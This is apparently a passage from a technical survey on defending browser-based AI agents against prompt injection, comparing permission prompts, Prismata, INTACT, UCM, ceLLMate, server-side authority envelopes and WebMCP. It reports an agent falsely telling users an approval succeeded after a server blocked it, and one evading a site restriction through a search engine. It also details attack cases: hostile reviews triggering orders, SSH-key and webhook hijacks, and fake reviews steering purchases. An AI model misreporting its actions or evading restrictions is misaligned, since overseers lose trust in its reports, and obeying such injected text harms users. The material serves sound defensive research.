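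Wu and colleagues would let users override and revoke the assistant's decisions, and would ask them about uncertain requests. A user who knowingly turns on such an assistant has delegated some decisions to it, as someone might let a human assistant choose a meeting time. A reflexive click on "Allow" is also weak consent. Predicting the user's answer therefore seems reasonable for sharing a film preference, where people mostly agree and a mistake does little harm. For an order or a bank transfer, the objection to prediction seems right, especially when the company that makes the agent holds the user responsible for the result.

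### What a prompt has to show

A person can check an action only if the prompt contains the facts that make it right or wrong. Wang, Li and Tian write that prompts with no context leave users essentially guessing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much more information helps. In one of its scenarios, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem.

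Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
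| The same facts, with the action's combined effect stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the last two prompts differed by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, users still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They also took twice as long to answer it as the short one, so showing it before every click would soon exhaust them.

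Longer prompts suit the few actions that are hard to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action and give stronger warnings for actions that the user cannot undo. An agent would then need to prompt the user before ordering a kettle, but not before adding it to the basket.

If an agent tried to place an order during a review summary, an informative prompt might read:

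```
Place order at https://shop.example
Item: 1 kettle, $34.90
Pay with: card ending 4417
Deliver to: 12 Mill Lane
You asked for: "Summarize the reviews"
Read before this step: 14 customer reviews, 1 advertisement
```

The item, price and card show exactly what the user is approving. The shop and delivery address show who will receive the money and the goods. In Hossen's setup test, a line like this would have shown the user the unfamiliar address that was about to receive the billing events. The user's own words make it obvious that the action doesn't match the task.

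The browser should fill in these lines from the action it is about to perform, because a misled agent may describe that action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues also tie each approval to the details the user reviewed and check again if those details change. If the page changed before the click, approval of a $34.90 order would not cover a $349 order.

A refusal also needs to be precise about what it covers. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had denied several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the customer refuses the order, the refusal should also cover placing it through the shop's chat assistant.

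The last line of the prompt is the hardest to get right because it should name the party whose content suggested the action, and nobody can reliably trace a model's choice to one piece of text. Hossain and colleagues' system takes the cautious approach of giving each new file the history of everything the agent read to make it. If the prompt on the checkout page followed that rule, it would list the reviews and the advertisement before every order, including the ones the customer requested, and customers would learn to ignore the line. The line would be a useful warning only if an agent placing an ordinary order had never received the reviews.

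## Limiting an agent to the parts of a page a task needs

An agent does not need the reviews to place an ordinary order, so software could remove them from the agent's copy of the page before the agent receives it. The same software could disable the account settings and leave the order button working. The software would have to know which elements the task needs, and few pages label their elements in a way that shows this.

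### Why someone has to read the page

A browsing agent's click doesn't show what it will do the way a command such as `send_email` does in a dedicated email tool, as Villa and Tan point out. Some program therefore has to read the page before it can decide what the agent may do there. If that program is a language model, a hostile review on the page can mislead it just as it can mislead the agent.

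One solution relies on the website's owner, who knows which parts of a page strangers write. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, UCM, in which the owner marks those parts and the system replaces them with placeholders. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, such as a review, it asks a separate model a question about that part alone. The answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so it cannot contain an instruction.

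Marking a site takes little work, but every site would have to do it. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules each for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They also had a model infer the labels from a copy of the page with its text removed. The model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

Two systems from 2026, Prismata and INTACT, try to protect users on sites whose owners have done nothing.

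### Prismata: judging a control from its path

Villa and Tan's Prismata, published in July, works between the browser and the agent. Every element in the DOM sits inside another, so a single chain of elements leads from the top of the page to each control. On the checkout page, the chain for the order button might be:

```
page > main > section "Checkout" > form > button "Place order"
```

Prismata gives a language model the user's task and this path, and uses the model to decide whether the task needs the button. The model receives nothing else from the page. A hostile review is on another branch of the tree, so its text can't affect the decision.

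This check can fail when the attacker's text is on the path. Suppose each review has a "Message this reviewer" button inside a block that includes the reviewer's display name. The model would read that name, which the reviewer chose, while judging the button.

Prismata therefore runs another check, working down from the top of the page. It labels each element by its author: the site's developer, a user, a business that the site hosts (such as a marketplace seller) or an outside party (such as an advertiser). At each level the model sees only the current element and those above it, and Prismata fixes the label before revealing the next level. When the model reaches a container headed "Customer reviews", it can label everything inside as users' content without reading it. Trust can fall on the way down but can't rise, so nothing inside a review can gain the developer's label. Villa and Tan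 took this idea from the Biba model of 1977, which stops trusted processes from reading less trusted data and less trusted processes from changing more trusted data.

Each element *e* gets a permission from both checks, and Prismata applies the stricter one:

cap(*e*) = min(cap_path(*e*), cap_author(*e*))

Another model, which reads only the user's task, decides whose content the task requires. Prismata removes the rest from the agent's copy of the page. If the task requires strangers' content, the agent can read it but not click or type in it. Before each action, ordinary code looks up the permission that the models set for the target and rejects the action if that permission is too low.

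This follows both 1975 principles much more closely than a limit on websites does. The grant consists of individual page elements chosen for one task, and the code checks every click against it. However, Prismata filters a captured copy of the page, so a script could change what a button does between the capture and the click. Villa and Tan note that an unprotected agent has the same problem.

### How often both checks could fail

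An attacker can influence both checks only if their text is on the path to a useful control and nothing above it shows that a stranger wrote what follows. Villa and Tan surveyed real pages to see how often this is possible. In their introduction, they describe the sample as more than 1,500 of the most visited sites. In their method section, they instead describe it as one page from each of 2,832 domains in Common Crawl, a public web archive, plus an equal number of pages from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. Language models labelled the content.

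| Paths to content the site's developer did not write | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% |
| With a control inside that content | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| With a control and no earlier sign of a stranger's content | 94 | 0.10% |
| The same, leaving out ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% |

Villa and Tan leave out links because opening a page on a well-built site shouldn't change anything. The agent in Hossen's summary attack started by following a link, but the harm came from a button on the next page. Prismata would have checked that button against the user's task.

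The 0.10% figure makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is, because most of the 90,408 paths lead to content with no control inside it, where this problem cannot arise. Of the 1,086 paths where it can, 94 (8.7%) had no earlier sign. Attackers also choose where to write, and one exposed place on a site may be enough. However, even if each of the 94 paths was on a different page, they would affect only 1.7% of the 5,664 pages. An attacker who reached one of these places would also have to fool the model, and the mistake would then affect only controls whose paths contain the attacker's text.

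### What Prismata's tests found

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop, a forum and a copy of GitLab. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacks were pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed the task was already complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content, for instance by clicking a malicious link.

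| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut attacks that succeeded | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| False-completion attacks that succeeded | 92.5% | 0% |
| Ignore-instructions attacks that succeeded | 100% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Prismata stopped nearly all of these attacks. When there was no attack, it lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. The agent was weak even without Prismata, so the effect on a stronger one could be quite different.

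Attacks that misuse a site's own features are the main reason to limit the controls an agent can use, but the evidence on them is weaker. Villa and Tan tested one in which the attacker tries to make the agent change the account's email address. It succeeded in 1 of 21 attempts without Prismata and in none of 21 with it, a difference too small to show much. Pop-ups are easier to stop because Prismata can completely remove an outside party's content.

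Prismata's extra models raised the cost of a run of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused earlier labels where it could. The total time spent on model requests rose to about two and a half times what it was before, though some requests can run at once. Prismata handles only text, so it would need changes to protect an agent that works from screenshots.

### INTACT: recording who wrote each element

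Prismata infers an element's author from headings and other clues in the page. Iqbal's INTACT, published in October, records which scripts created or changed an element. Before a page loads, INTACT adds code that wraps the browser functions scripts use to make these changes. When a script calls one of these functions, the code checks which script is running and records its domain. INTACT marks an element as third-party if another company's script created or changed it, and treats a change as untrusted if it can't identify the script. The page's own scripts could tamper with the recording code because it runs alongside them, so Iqbal suggests building it into the browser.

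Browsers don't normally keep such a record. If an advertiser's script adds a "Buy now" button to the shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. In September 2026 Iqbal loaded the home pages of 1,270 popular websites to measure the effect. Third parties accounted for 10% of the elements on an average page when judged by origin, but 22.7% according to INTACT's records. The browser had attributed 58.7% of third-party elements, and about 90% of those that accept text, to the site itself.

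Iqbal's main criticism of origin-based defences is that they miss third-party content inside a permitted page. Chrome's agent can hide a frame from an unrelated origin, but text that an advertiser's script writes directly into a shop's page gets through because it has the shop's origin.

Iqbal also criticizes defences based on labels. An owner can't label everything in advance, because third-party scripts add content while the page runs. If a model infers the labels, the defence again depends on a model's judgment. Anything the labels miss reaches the agent, which also reads the rest of the page. Iqbal cites UCM's own tests, in which mislabelling one element raised attack success from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on a written warning to the model.

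The criticism of origins is well supported, although the 58.7% includes elements that the site created and a third party only changed. For example, INTACT would count the order button as third-party if an analytics company's script added code to track clicks on it. Such elements made up about a fifth of what the browser missed on an average page.

The criticism of labels is weaker. UCM's 6% and 8% have margins of error of 5 and 8 percentage points, so they are weak evidence of how much protection a labelling mistake removes. Prismata's path check also doesn't depend on the author labels, so it could still disable the account settings if Prismata mistook a hostile review for the shop's own text.

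INTACT records which script delivered a piece of text but not who wrote it, a gap that labels can fill. The shop's own software delivers the customer reviews, so INTACT treats them as the shop's content. Prismata can recognize them as reviews from their heading.

### INTACT: one element at a time

INTACT can contain a hostile review even though it counts the review as the shop's. It first splits the page into pieces of about 1,500 characters and has a model choose the piece where the task can best be done. The model then goes through that piece one element at a time. For each element, it receives:

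- the user's request
- the element's own text and attributes
- a list of the steps chosen so far, without any text from the page
- whether the element is part of a form

The model decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. INTACT's code attaches the decision to that element, so the model can't direct the action at a different one.

Before each step, the code checks that the element supports the action. For example, a paragraph outside any link or button can't be clicked. If a review contains an instruction to press the order button, it can at most cause an attempt to click the review itself, which the code rejects. INTACT also asks the user before acting on any third-party element.

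Iqbal tested the design on 1,091 of the real pages, adding one attack to each. Iqbal told the model, gpt-6-luna, to follow injected instructions so that the results would not depend on its ability to resist them. Iqbal compared the design with an ordinary planner, which reads the whole page at once.

| What the attack asked the agent to do | Ordinary planner followed it | Passed INTACT's planner |
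|---|---|---|
| Act on someone else's element | 404 of 545 (74.1%) | 8 of 545 (1.5%) |
| Act on the attacker's own element | 393 of 546 (72.0%) | 132 of 546 (24.2%) |
| Both kinds | 797 of 1,091 (73.1%) | 140 of 1,091 (12.8%) |

Showing the model each element separately works well when the instruction is in one element and the target is another. It helps less when they are the same element, such as a fake "Continue" button, which looks like a normal next step on its own. Clicks on that button accounted for 101 of the 132 attacks in the second row. Even so, INTACT never copied the requested page data into an attacker's field, while the ordinary planner did in 345 of the 546 attacks.

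Each of the 140 attacks that passed the planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The protection then depends on the user, and people often approve requests they should refuse. Such requests are at least rare with INTACT, since 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks needed no consent. Of the other 112 tasks, 58 involved cookie notices and similar dialogs, and 22 involved domains that belonged to the site itself.

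### What isolation costs

INTACT disrupted 40 of 1,091 tasks (3.7%) by Iqbal's measure. A language model judged whether each plan chose suitable elements, and a task counted as disrupted if only the ordinary planner's plan was judged suitable. The real rate is probably higher, because the judgments were inconclusive for about a third of the plans and nobody carried the plans out. Among the 611 tasks with conclusive judgments on both plans, 6.5% were disrupted.

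Some requests conflict with INTACT's design. An agent has to compare prices to buy the cheapest kettle, but INTACT's model never receives one product's price while deciding on another.

Planning also took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that deciding on many elements at once would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. The median cost per task rose from $0.0021 to $0.0045.

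### Why the attack figures are not comparable

Prismata's 0.7% doesn't show that it is safer than INTACT, at 12.8%, because the two figures measure different things. For Prismata, Villa and Tan counted clicks by a working agent whose model could resist the attack. For INTACT, Iqbal counted steps in a plan before the user could refuse them, and the model that made the plan was instructed to obey the attacker. The websites, models and attacks also differed.

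UCM's measured attack success rate depends on the test. Nikolić and colleagues measured a rate of 0% with correct labels. Zverev and colleagues later tested UCM on 28 linked websites and assumed that an attacker controls the output of any model that reads untrusted text. In that test, 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks succeeded against UCM, compared with 53.2% to 73.2% against a defence based on origins. None succeeded against their own system, SPIDES, which relies on website operators to label each element. Ranking Prismata and INTACT would require a shared test like this one.

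### Both systems on the checkout page

Suppose the customer asks an agent to order the item in the basket. If the models label everything correctly, the two systems would treat the page as follows:

| Part of the page | Prismata | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Address and card fields | Usable | Usable, each judged separately |
| Order button | Usable | Usable, judged without the reviews |
| Account settings | Readable, with the controls disabled | Left alone, because the request does not mention them |
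| Customer reviews | Removed | Unable to influence decisions on other elements |
| Advertisement | Removed | Any action needs the customer's consent |

Because Prismata removes the reviews, a purchase prompt that listed them among the things the agent had read would be a useful warning.

If the customer asks for a summary of the reviews instead, Prismata keeps the reviews as read-only text and disables the order button. A hostile review could still distort the summary, but it couldn't trigger a purchase. INTACT should also leave the order button unused, since the model would see only the button and a request for a summary. Iqbal did not test summaries, though, and a model that reads each review separately would need another step to combine them.

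Many online shops put the card number field in a payment company's frame. Prismata would probably treat the frame as third-party content and make it read-only, so the agent couldn't pay. INTACT would let the agent type in the frame after the customer agreed. Iqbal worked through a page like this where the payment company had added a hidden field for the names of the items in the basket. The ordinary planner filled it in, but INTACT's planner had no access to the names when it reached the field.

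The trade-off is harder in Hossen's webhook attack, where a setup guide contained the attacker's address. Prismata would have to let the agent read the guide and use the settings form, so the attack could succeed. INTACT keeps text from one element out of decisions on another, so its planner couldn't copy either the attacker's address or a legitimate one into the form.

### Attacks within the task's authority

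Suppose the customer asks for the best-reviewed kettle under $50, and a seller has posted fake reviews of its own kettle. The agent reads the reviews, chooses that kettle and orders it, all of which the customer asked it to do. Every access the attacker wants is already in N, the set of accesses the task needs. Any grant that lets the agent finish the task must include N, so it also allows the attack. Prismata would leave the reviews readable, and INTACT would treat them as the shop's own content.

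Such attacks can work about as well as injected instructions. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that invented reviews containing no instructions led language models to choose the attacker's listing in 60.4% of queries, compared with 66.0% for explicit injections. The reviews also swayed commercial browser agents. The attacker wrote a quarter of the reviews on each page, which would take more effort for a product with thousands of genuine reviews.

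UCM's restricted answers don't solve this problem. An agent can ask whether each hidden review is positive, and a fake positive review will correctly produce a "yes". But UCM examines each review separately, so one review can't change how the model reads the others. An attacker has to write a large share of the reviews to change the overall result.

Sellers can also influence agents without fake reviews. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that having an AI model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers raised the products' market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Marketplaces can influence agents too. In *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), agents bought the product that best met the user's request in 78.6% of runs on neutral marketplaces, but in only 17.3% when the marketplaces used common sales techniques such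 as sponsored placement, hidden costs and badges. Nobody had attacked these agents, and they used only the access they needed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed rule can prevent all such manipulation. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on that statement if the approval is real, but the same sentence is an attack if someone invented it. A fixed rule would either ignore such statements and block genuine refunds, or accept them and let false ones through. Reviews pose the same problem.

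The argument does not apply when the agent can check a claim. When Zendel and colleagues told agents to look for independent support before acting on certain claims in reviews, attack success fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. They did not test attackers who adapted to this instruction, for instance by posting matching claims on several sites. More reasoning also helped in Li and colleagues' marketplace tests. On a general shopping site with all the sales techniques in use, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product in 51.7% of runs with little reasoning and 90.0% with more. With more than 2,000 products to search, however, the agent never found the best one, even with more reasoning, until the researchers gave it a procedure for checking its choice, which raised its success rate to 80%.

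## Checking the request where it takes effect

If a customer asks an agent to buy a kettle, fake reviews may lead it to order the wrong one. But many attacks need the shop to do something the customer didn't ask for, such as change the email address on the account. Whatever text misled the agent, that change happens only when the browser sends a request to the shop's server and the server carries it out. Checking the request doesn't require predicting what a button will do, as limiting page elements does.

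### Why rules about clicks are weak

The same click command can open an email or delete it, so anyone writing a rule about clicks has to guess at their effects. An agent can get around a rule about which websites it may open if the rule applies to only one of its commands. Meng and colleagues examined an attack on Operator, an early OpenAI browsing agent, in which text in a public GitHub issue sent the agent to the user's account on the discussion site Hacker News to copy a private email address. One defence is to stop the agent's "navigate" command from opening Hacker News. When Meng and colleagues tried such a restriction with the browser-use framework, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

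The rule failed because it restricted a command rather than access to the website. A page can also load through a link or a redirect, and complete mediation would check those routes too. Chrome's published design would catch this bypass because it checks each move to a new origin. The same problem remains within a site, where the agent might place an order through the order button, the Enter key or the shop's chat assistant.

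### ceLLMate: naming what a request does

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to fetch pages from a server or submit data to it. Each request has an address and a method, usually GET for fetching or POST for submitting. On GitLab, whichever button the agent clicked, a POST request to the address ending in `/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key, a credential that gives its holder access to the user's code.

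Outsiders can't always tell what a request does, so ceLLMate relies on each website to publish a list of requests and their meanings, called an agent sitemap. Part of the list for shop.example might be:

| Request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GET /basket | ViewBasket |
| GET /reviews | ViewReviews |
| POST /checkout/order | PlaceOrder |
| POST /account/email | ChangeEmail |

The site's developers also write policies that allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition. One policy might allow PlaceOrder only up to a certain total. For each task, ceLLMate then works as follows:

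1. A language model reads the user's request and lists the websites the task needs.
2. For each website, the model picks the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in details such as a $50 limit.
3. The user reviews the policies and can change them before approving.
4. While the agent works, a browser extension checks each request against the approved policies.

If *m* is the website's map and P is the set of actions in the approved policies, the browser lets a request *r* through only if

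*m*(*r*) ∈ P

and any condition on that action holds. For a summary of the reviews, P would contain ViewReviews but not PlaceOrder. The browser would therefore block an order, even if a hostile review had completely convinced the agent to place one.

The model that picks the policies receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence its choice. The policies then stay the same until the user changes them, whereas Chrome's sets of origins can grow while the agent reads.

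Conditions are harder to enforce than simple permissions. A limit of $50 per order would still allow two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page beforehand and remember it, which is the kind of shortcut Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. If the agent raised the quantity and ordered before the page updated, the check would use the old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by making the agent wait for each action to take effect.

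### How well ceLLMate worked

Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies on 209 tasks. The first three rows of the table show how often each model picked exactly the right policies. The last row covers retail tasks with a condition, where the model also had to fill in the details correctly.

| Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (149) | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
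| Travel (36) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Version control (24) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Retail, policies and details (32) | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |

Every model picked the right policies in more than 94% of tasks in each category. The models did worse when they also had to fill in details, often because they left out a value such as a quantity. The tasks were clearer than many real requests because Meng and colleagues rewrote them to name a website and include realistic limits.

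Some mistakes gave the agent access it didn't need. In one task, the user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist at John Lewis, a department store. The model instead chose a policy for adding items under a certain price to the shopping cart. The user would have to notice the mistake before approving.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues used WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents. Its attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against every model they tried, so they assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent. They wrote a script for each of WASP's 12 attack goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's SSH key. The user had asked the agent only to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate chose policies for reading and writing issues, and these blocked all 12 scripts.

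This shows that the check works even when the model's resistance has completely failed. However, every script needed an action that the policies excluded. Meng and colleagues did not test WASP's attacks on Reddit, where posting a comment is legitimate and the harm comes from the comment's content.

The checks also added little delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.9 seconds without ceLLMate. ceLLMate added 7.25% (about one second) with a map of 100 entries and 15% (about two seconds) with 300 entries. An agent's model usually takes much longer than that to choose its actions.

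### What ceLLMate can miss

The main practical obstacle is the need for websites to cooperate. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab map by hand, with entries for 51 functions, and someone would have to update it whenever those functions changed. They suggest that trusted outsiders could help, much as EasyList's maintainers supply filter lists for ad blockers. ceLLMate can block websites unrelated to the task without those sites' help, but it needs a map to tell one action from another within a site.

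If a map leaves out a request or describes it incorrectly, the user has no more protection than before. This conflicts with the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, under which the browser would refuse any request it did not recognize. That would be safer, but an outdated map could then stop the whole site from working.

ceLLMate also does not track where data came from. In the GitLab test, the agent had permission to read and write issues, so a hostile issue could lead it to copy text from a confidential issue into a public comment. Both accesses would fit the policy.

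ceLLMate can limit what the agent reads only by blocking or allowing whole requests. If one request fetches the entire checkout page, ceLLMate can't show the agent the basket while hiding the reviews. The element-level systems are better at hiding part of a page.

Some traffic is not checked. Many sites send live updates through WebSockets, which are connections that stay open. These often carry messages in a site's own format, which ceLLMate does not interpret. The extension also assumes that no other extension is interfering with requests. BragJack used an extension that altered network traffic, so this assumption may fail during an attack. Building the check into the browser would remove the need for this assumption.

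### Hossen's check on the server

Hossen puts the check on the website's server, which receives the request and decides whether to act on it. Before the agent starts, the server receives the set of approvals or registrations that the user's task allows. Hossen calls this set the task's authority envelope. If E(*t*) is the envelope for task *t*, the server accepts a request *r* only if

*r* ∈ E(*t*)

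For an approval, *r* consists of the client (the application asking for access), the account it wants to use, and the scope (what it could do with that account). For a webhook, *r* is the delivery address. If the user asks only for a summary, E(*t*) is empty, so the server refuses every approval.

The check compares what the page chose with what the user chose, which supplies some of the information that an ordinary access check lacks. It does not need to trace the model's reasoning, and it covers every route to the protected endpoint, whether the agent follows a link or finds the form through a menu.

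Every attack in Hossen's main tests succeeded without the check. After the check was added, the agents still tried to carry out the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, but the server rejected every attempt. It received 103 requests because some agents tried again after a refusal. In another 73 runs, the user's task named the application and account, or the delivery address, and the server allowed the action every time.

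The 70 rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attack tasks had empty envelopes and the server would have refused any request. The test with mismatched accounts is a better test of precision. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 13 requests for the wrong account, and the server rejected them all because the envelope named the account as well as the application. An envelope that named only the application would have let them through.

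The 73 successes are also weak evidence of how well a system could derive an envelope from ordinary language. Hossen wrote the envelope by hand for 40 of those runs. For the other 33, a simple program extracted it from the user's request, but the program recognized only the two task wordings used in the tests. The results therefore show that the server can enforce a correct envelope, but not how often an envelope would be correct in real use.

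The check has two gaps. First, it compares the scope with the server's own record of the application's request, not with anything the user said, so an application that asked for too much access to the right account would pass. Hossen therefore recommends including the scope in a real envelope. Second, an attacker could send the agent to an unprotected endpoint that has the same effect.

Even when the server refuses a request, the user may think it succeeded. In two of 53 runs where the server blocked an approval, the agent told the user that it had approved the access. The service should therefore report its decision to the user directly.

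### Who writes the permitted set

Both systems work best when the user is specific. Hossen's setup task, "Complete any pending setup tasks shown in the billing pipeline integration guide", includes no delivery address, so its envelope is empty. The server would therefore reject any address from the guide, whether it was legitimate or the attacker's. The experiment did not measure how often legitimate addresses would be rejected, because the only addresses in the guides were the attacker's.

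ceLLMate is just as strict. Meng and colleagues give "follow the commands on website.com" as an example of a request too vague to support a policy. They also reject "purchase a coffee maker", because it does not name a shop. In both cases the agent gets no access.

Refusing is safer than guessing, but people use agents partly so that they don't have to work out the details. A user could repeat the request with the missing address, as Hossen suggests, but this helps only if the user gets the address from a reliable source. If the user copies it from the agent's summary of a hostile guide, the attacker has still chosen the address.

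A language model could write the envelope from the user's request, without reading any web pages. Its mistakes would block something the user wanted or allow something the user didn't want. An employer could instead write envelopes for routine jobs, such as registering the company's own webhook address, but not for every request its staff might make.

For many requests, a partly specified envelope may be enough. Suppose a customer asks for the best-reviewed kettle under $50, delivered to their home. Nobody can name the kettle in advance, but the envelope can limit the agent to one order under $50, paid for with the customer's usual card and sent to the home address. These limits would prevent a hostile review from redirecting the kettle to someone else, but fake reviews could still influence which kettle the agent buys.

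### How the service receives it

The server also needs a way to receive the envelope. In Hossen's tests, the envelope arrived automatically because Hossen ran the server. A real service would have to recognize that an agent was using the customer's session and get the envelope through a channel that web pages could not alter. If an agent looked like an ordinary customer, the server would have no envelope to check and would probably accept the request.

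This is easiest for an organization that runs agents on its own applications, since it controls both. For other services, the agent's maker would have to send the envelope in a form the service understood and trusted. Hossen points to several proposals for giving agents their own identities and limited permissions, which could carry this information.

The browser could do some of this checking instead. A webhook request contains the full delivery address, so ceLLMate or a similar system could compare it with the one the user named. But the approval request in Hossen's test did not contain the application or account. The server kept those details in its own records, so only the server could reliably compare them.

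Hardy's capabilities could provide a more thorough solution. The service could give the agent a credential that works only for one approval, so the agent would not need the customer's session for that job. Hossen's check restricts what the agent can do at one endpoint but leaves it with the whole session.

### agent-permissions.json: rules an agent may ignore

Websites can also state in advance what agents may do. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that each site publish a file called agent-permissions.json. They modelled it on robots.txt, the file sites use to ask search engines not to visit certain pages.

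The proposed file can contain rules for individual page elements. A shop could use this one to require a person's approval before an agent clicks the order button:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#place-order",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

Other rules can limit how often an agent acts, for example to ten posts an hour. The file can also include instructions in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages, and point agents to a more suitable interface if the site has one.

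Compliance is voluntary. Software that checks the element rules before every click and blocks any click that breaks them places a firm limit on its own agent, but other agents can ignore the file. Marro and colleagues call the proposal "non-enforceable by design". They expect agents to comply to avoid being blocked, which would let websites concentrate on blocking those that don't.

The written instructions are even weaker, because a model has to interpret them. They also give a hostile website another place to put a prompt injection. Marro and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the file as untrusted.

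Even if every agent complied with the file, it would not achieve least privilege, because it describes what the website permits, and that is the same whether the customer wants to buy a kettle or read its reviews. The site's interests may also differ from the customer's. To make comparison shopping harder, for instance, a shop could forbid agents from reading its prices.

### WebMCP: named tools

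WebMCP, which Chrome (2026) describes as a proposed web standard, lets a website offer agents named tools, each with a description and a list of the information it needs. On a checkout page, an agent could call a tool named `place_order` instead of working out which button to click. According to *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, the browser passes the call to the page, and the page's code carries it out in the user's session.

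A named tool is easier to control than a click. The browser or the agent's software could leave `place_order` out of the tools available when the agent is summarising reviews, or ask the customer before using it. Websites can help by labelling tools as read-only, as having serious consequences or as returning text from untrusted sources. But Chrome's guidance for websites (Chrome, 2026) presents these labels as signals to the agent, and they do not restrict what the tool can do.

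By default, the browser doesn't let a frame from another origin register tools or use those of the surrounding page, so the advertisement from ads.example could not offer the agent its own tool on the checkout page.

However, WebMCP does not require an agent to use the tools. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* notes that ChatGPT may use ordinary browser controls when a page has no suitable tool. Unless the browser also restricts clicks, an agent without access to `place_order` could still press the order button.

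Tools may even increase what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that they may offer functions not otherwise on the page. This could happen with a preview from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* explains that the preview lets a site owner turn on WebMCP with a single switch. If the site already has a server that offers tools to AI models, Cloudflare's code makes every tool on that server's list available to visiting agents and runs it with the visitor's existing session. An owner who did not review the list could expose more than they intended.

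#### Chrome's warning

On 9 June 2026, Chrome (2026) warned developers about two ways attackers could use WebMCP. A hostile website could hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. A tool on an honest website could also return hostile text written by someone else, such as a customer comment. The agent would read either kind of text, just as it reads a web page. Chrome said no model by itself could guarantee safety against such attacks.

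Chrome recommended that agents use only the websites relevant to a task and ask the user before important actions. It advised developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly says otherwise. That default is sensible when websites are honest, but a hostile website can label a dangerous tool as read-only. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI treats tool descriptions and results as untrusted and reviews every call for safety.

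### Adoption by late 2026

WebMCP has moved beyond demonstrations, but few websites use it. Shopify, which hosts online shops, said in August that every shop using its standard Liquid storefront offered WebMCP tools. One tool took the customer to the checkout without placing the order. Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* that by late September, agents could also update a checkout and place the order once the buyer confirmed it.

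OpenAI added WebMCP support to the browser in its desktop app in August. Chrome and Microsoft Edge were running public trials. Nabors (2026) wrote in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that Chrome's trial would continue through version 156. Mozilla was neutral on the proposal, while the team behind Safari's WebKit engine opposed it. WebMCP was still a draft from a W3C community group, not an official web standard.

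Cloudflare's scans had found WebMCP on 2,853 domains and robots.txt on 90,723 as of 12 October 2026, according to LLMBase's *Agent Standards*. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* says the scans cover the 200,000 most popular domains, except unreachable sites and some irrelevant categories. freeCodeCamp reported that a scan in May covered 111,076 domains. If October's scan was about the same size, roughly 2.6% of the domains offered WebMCP. The scans leave out shops outside the top 200,000 and don't show how often agents use WebMCP tools.

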